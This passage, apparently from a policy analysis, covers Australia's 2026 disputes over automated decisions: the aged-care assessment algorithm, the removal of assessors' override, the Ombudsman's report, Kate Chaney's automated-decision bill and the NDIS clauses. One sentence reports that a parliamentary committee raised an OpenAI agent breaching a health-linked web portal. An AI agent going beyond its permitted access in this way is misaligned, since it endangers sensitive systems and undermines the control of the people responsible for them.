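The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*. The report came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the public could not tell how answers produced results. The earlier trials involved previous versions of the tool and previous legislation.

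The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, eleven months after assessors lost the override and less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results. An expert could test the disclosure by inventing a set of answers, working out the level from the published rules and checking whether the tool gave the same one.

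The investigation did not examine whether results were clinically right, or how often people received a wrong one. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but examples can't show how common errors were. After a year of public argument, nobody had published the share of people the tool placed at the wrong level, or compared it with the share assessors would have got wrong on their own.

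The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let officials replace the tool's result if it was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, fourteen months after the override ended. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

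In November a Senate committee's interim report called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. The committee linked the tool's scoring to severe delays in care. The sector's watchdog, the Inspector-General of Aged Care, had blamed flaws in the tool, long waits and higher charges together for "accelerating decline" in its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026). That makes it difficult to say how much harm the algorithm did by itself. About 113,000 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the override ended, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

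### The general law that Australia still lacks

Both disputes might have gone differently if Australia had had a general law on automated decisions. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended such a law (recommendation 17.1) and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (recommendation 17.2). The Ombudsman found that the aged-care department had not complied with either recommendation, although a single department could not realistically have set up a monitoring body for the whole government.

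A Senate committee on AI had also called for a legal framework in November 2024 (iTnews, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*). The government tabled its reply sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australian Government response*, 2026). In the meantime, the department had removed the override in aged care. When the reply was tabled, the Ombudsman was about to investigate.

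On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which Ryan seconded. According to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions. For high-risk decisions, they would also have to provide human oversight, including the power to override the result. People would get a right to a fast review. The duties would apply to every federal agency, whereas the government's aged-care fix covered only results that were "clearly incorrect".

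The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that Chaney acknowledged automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently. Organisations for older and disabled people supported the bill. She also cited a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but the survey drew on consultation in her own electorate, so it is weak evidence of national opinion.

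The bill is unlikely to become law, because Labor's majority in the House can block it and Australian governments rarely let a bill from an individual member pass. The senators who passed the aged-care override might well support it, but then, like Ruston's bill, it would have passed the Senate and not the House. Its best chance of having an effect is probably for the government to adopt parts of it.

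In August, Parliament also set up a joint committee to look at AI more broadly. In October, the committee wrote to the prime minister about an OpenAI agent that had breached a web portal linked to the health system. It recommended independent safety experts inside leading AI companies and a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, of which Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* highlights copyright payments and a new safety regulator.

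Those proposals deal with a different problem, since a regulator of AI companies would have no obvious reason to examine an aged-care algorithm that a department wrote into its own rules, especially one that the department says is not AI. Chaney's bill avoids the dispute over what counts as AI because it applies to automated decisions made with any technology.

### What one parliament's year can show

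Parliament reviewed automation in the NDIS before it was used, and that review led to a week's notice of some procedures. The aged care review came after rollout and led to publication of an algorithm and the promise of a limited way to challenge it. This difference does not show that late review works better, because the politics of the two cases also differed. The Coalition's position decided the Senate vote each time, and it supported the government on the NDIS but opposed it on aged care. Automation was also a side issue in the NDIS bill, which involved billions of dollars in savings, whereas it was the main complaint in aged care, where thousands of families already had experience of the tool.

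The Senate had more power over the NDIS clauses than over aged care, but less evidence to act on. Labor has no Senate majority, so in August senators could have refused to pass the clauses or insisted on published error rates if the Coalition had agreed. However, they had no results from the new arrangements to help persuade it. On aged care, senators had complaints, review outcomes and evidence from officials, but restoring the override required a new law, which the House could block.

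Both reviews come from one country, where the government doesn't control the upper house. A parliament with a single chamber, or with a secure government majority in both, might not have managed even this much review. The NDIS clauses are also too new to judge. If the agency applies them carefully, a week's notice could turn out to have been enough.

Senators will have another opportunity when the minister wants to automate more of the NDIS law, such as the section on budgets. The minister would do this through an instrument, which the Senate can disallow without the House's agreement. By then the agency should have some experience with automated claims under the new clauses, and senators could ask for a tested sample of those claims before deciding.
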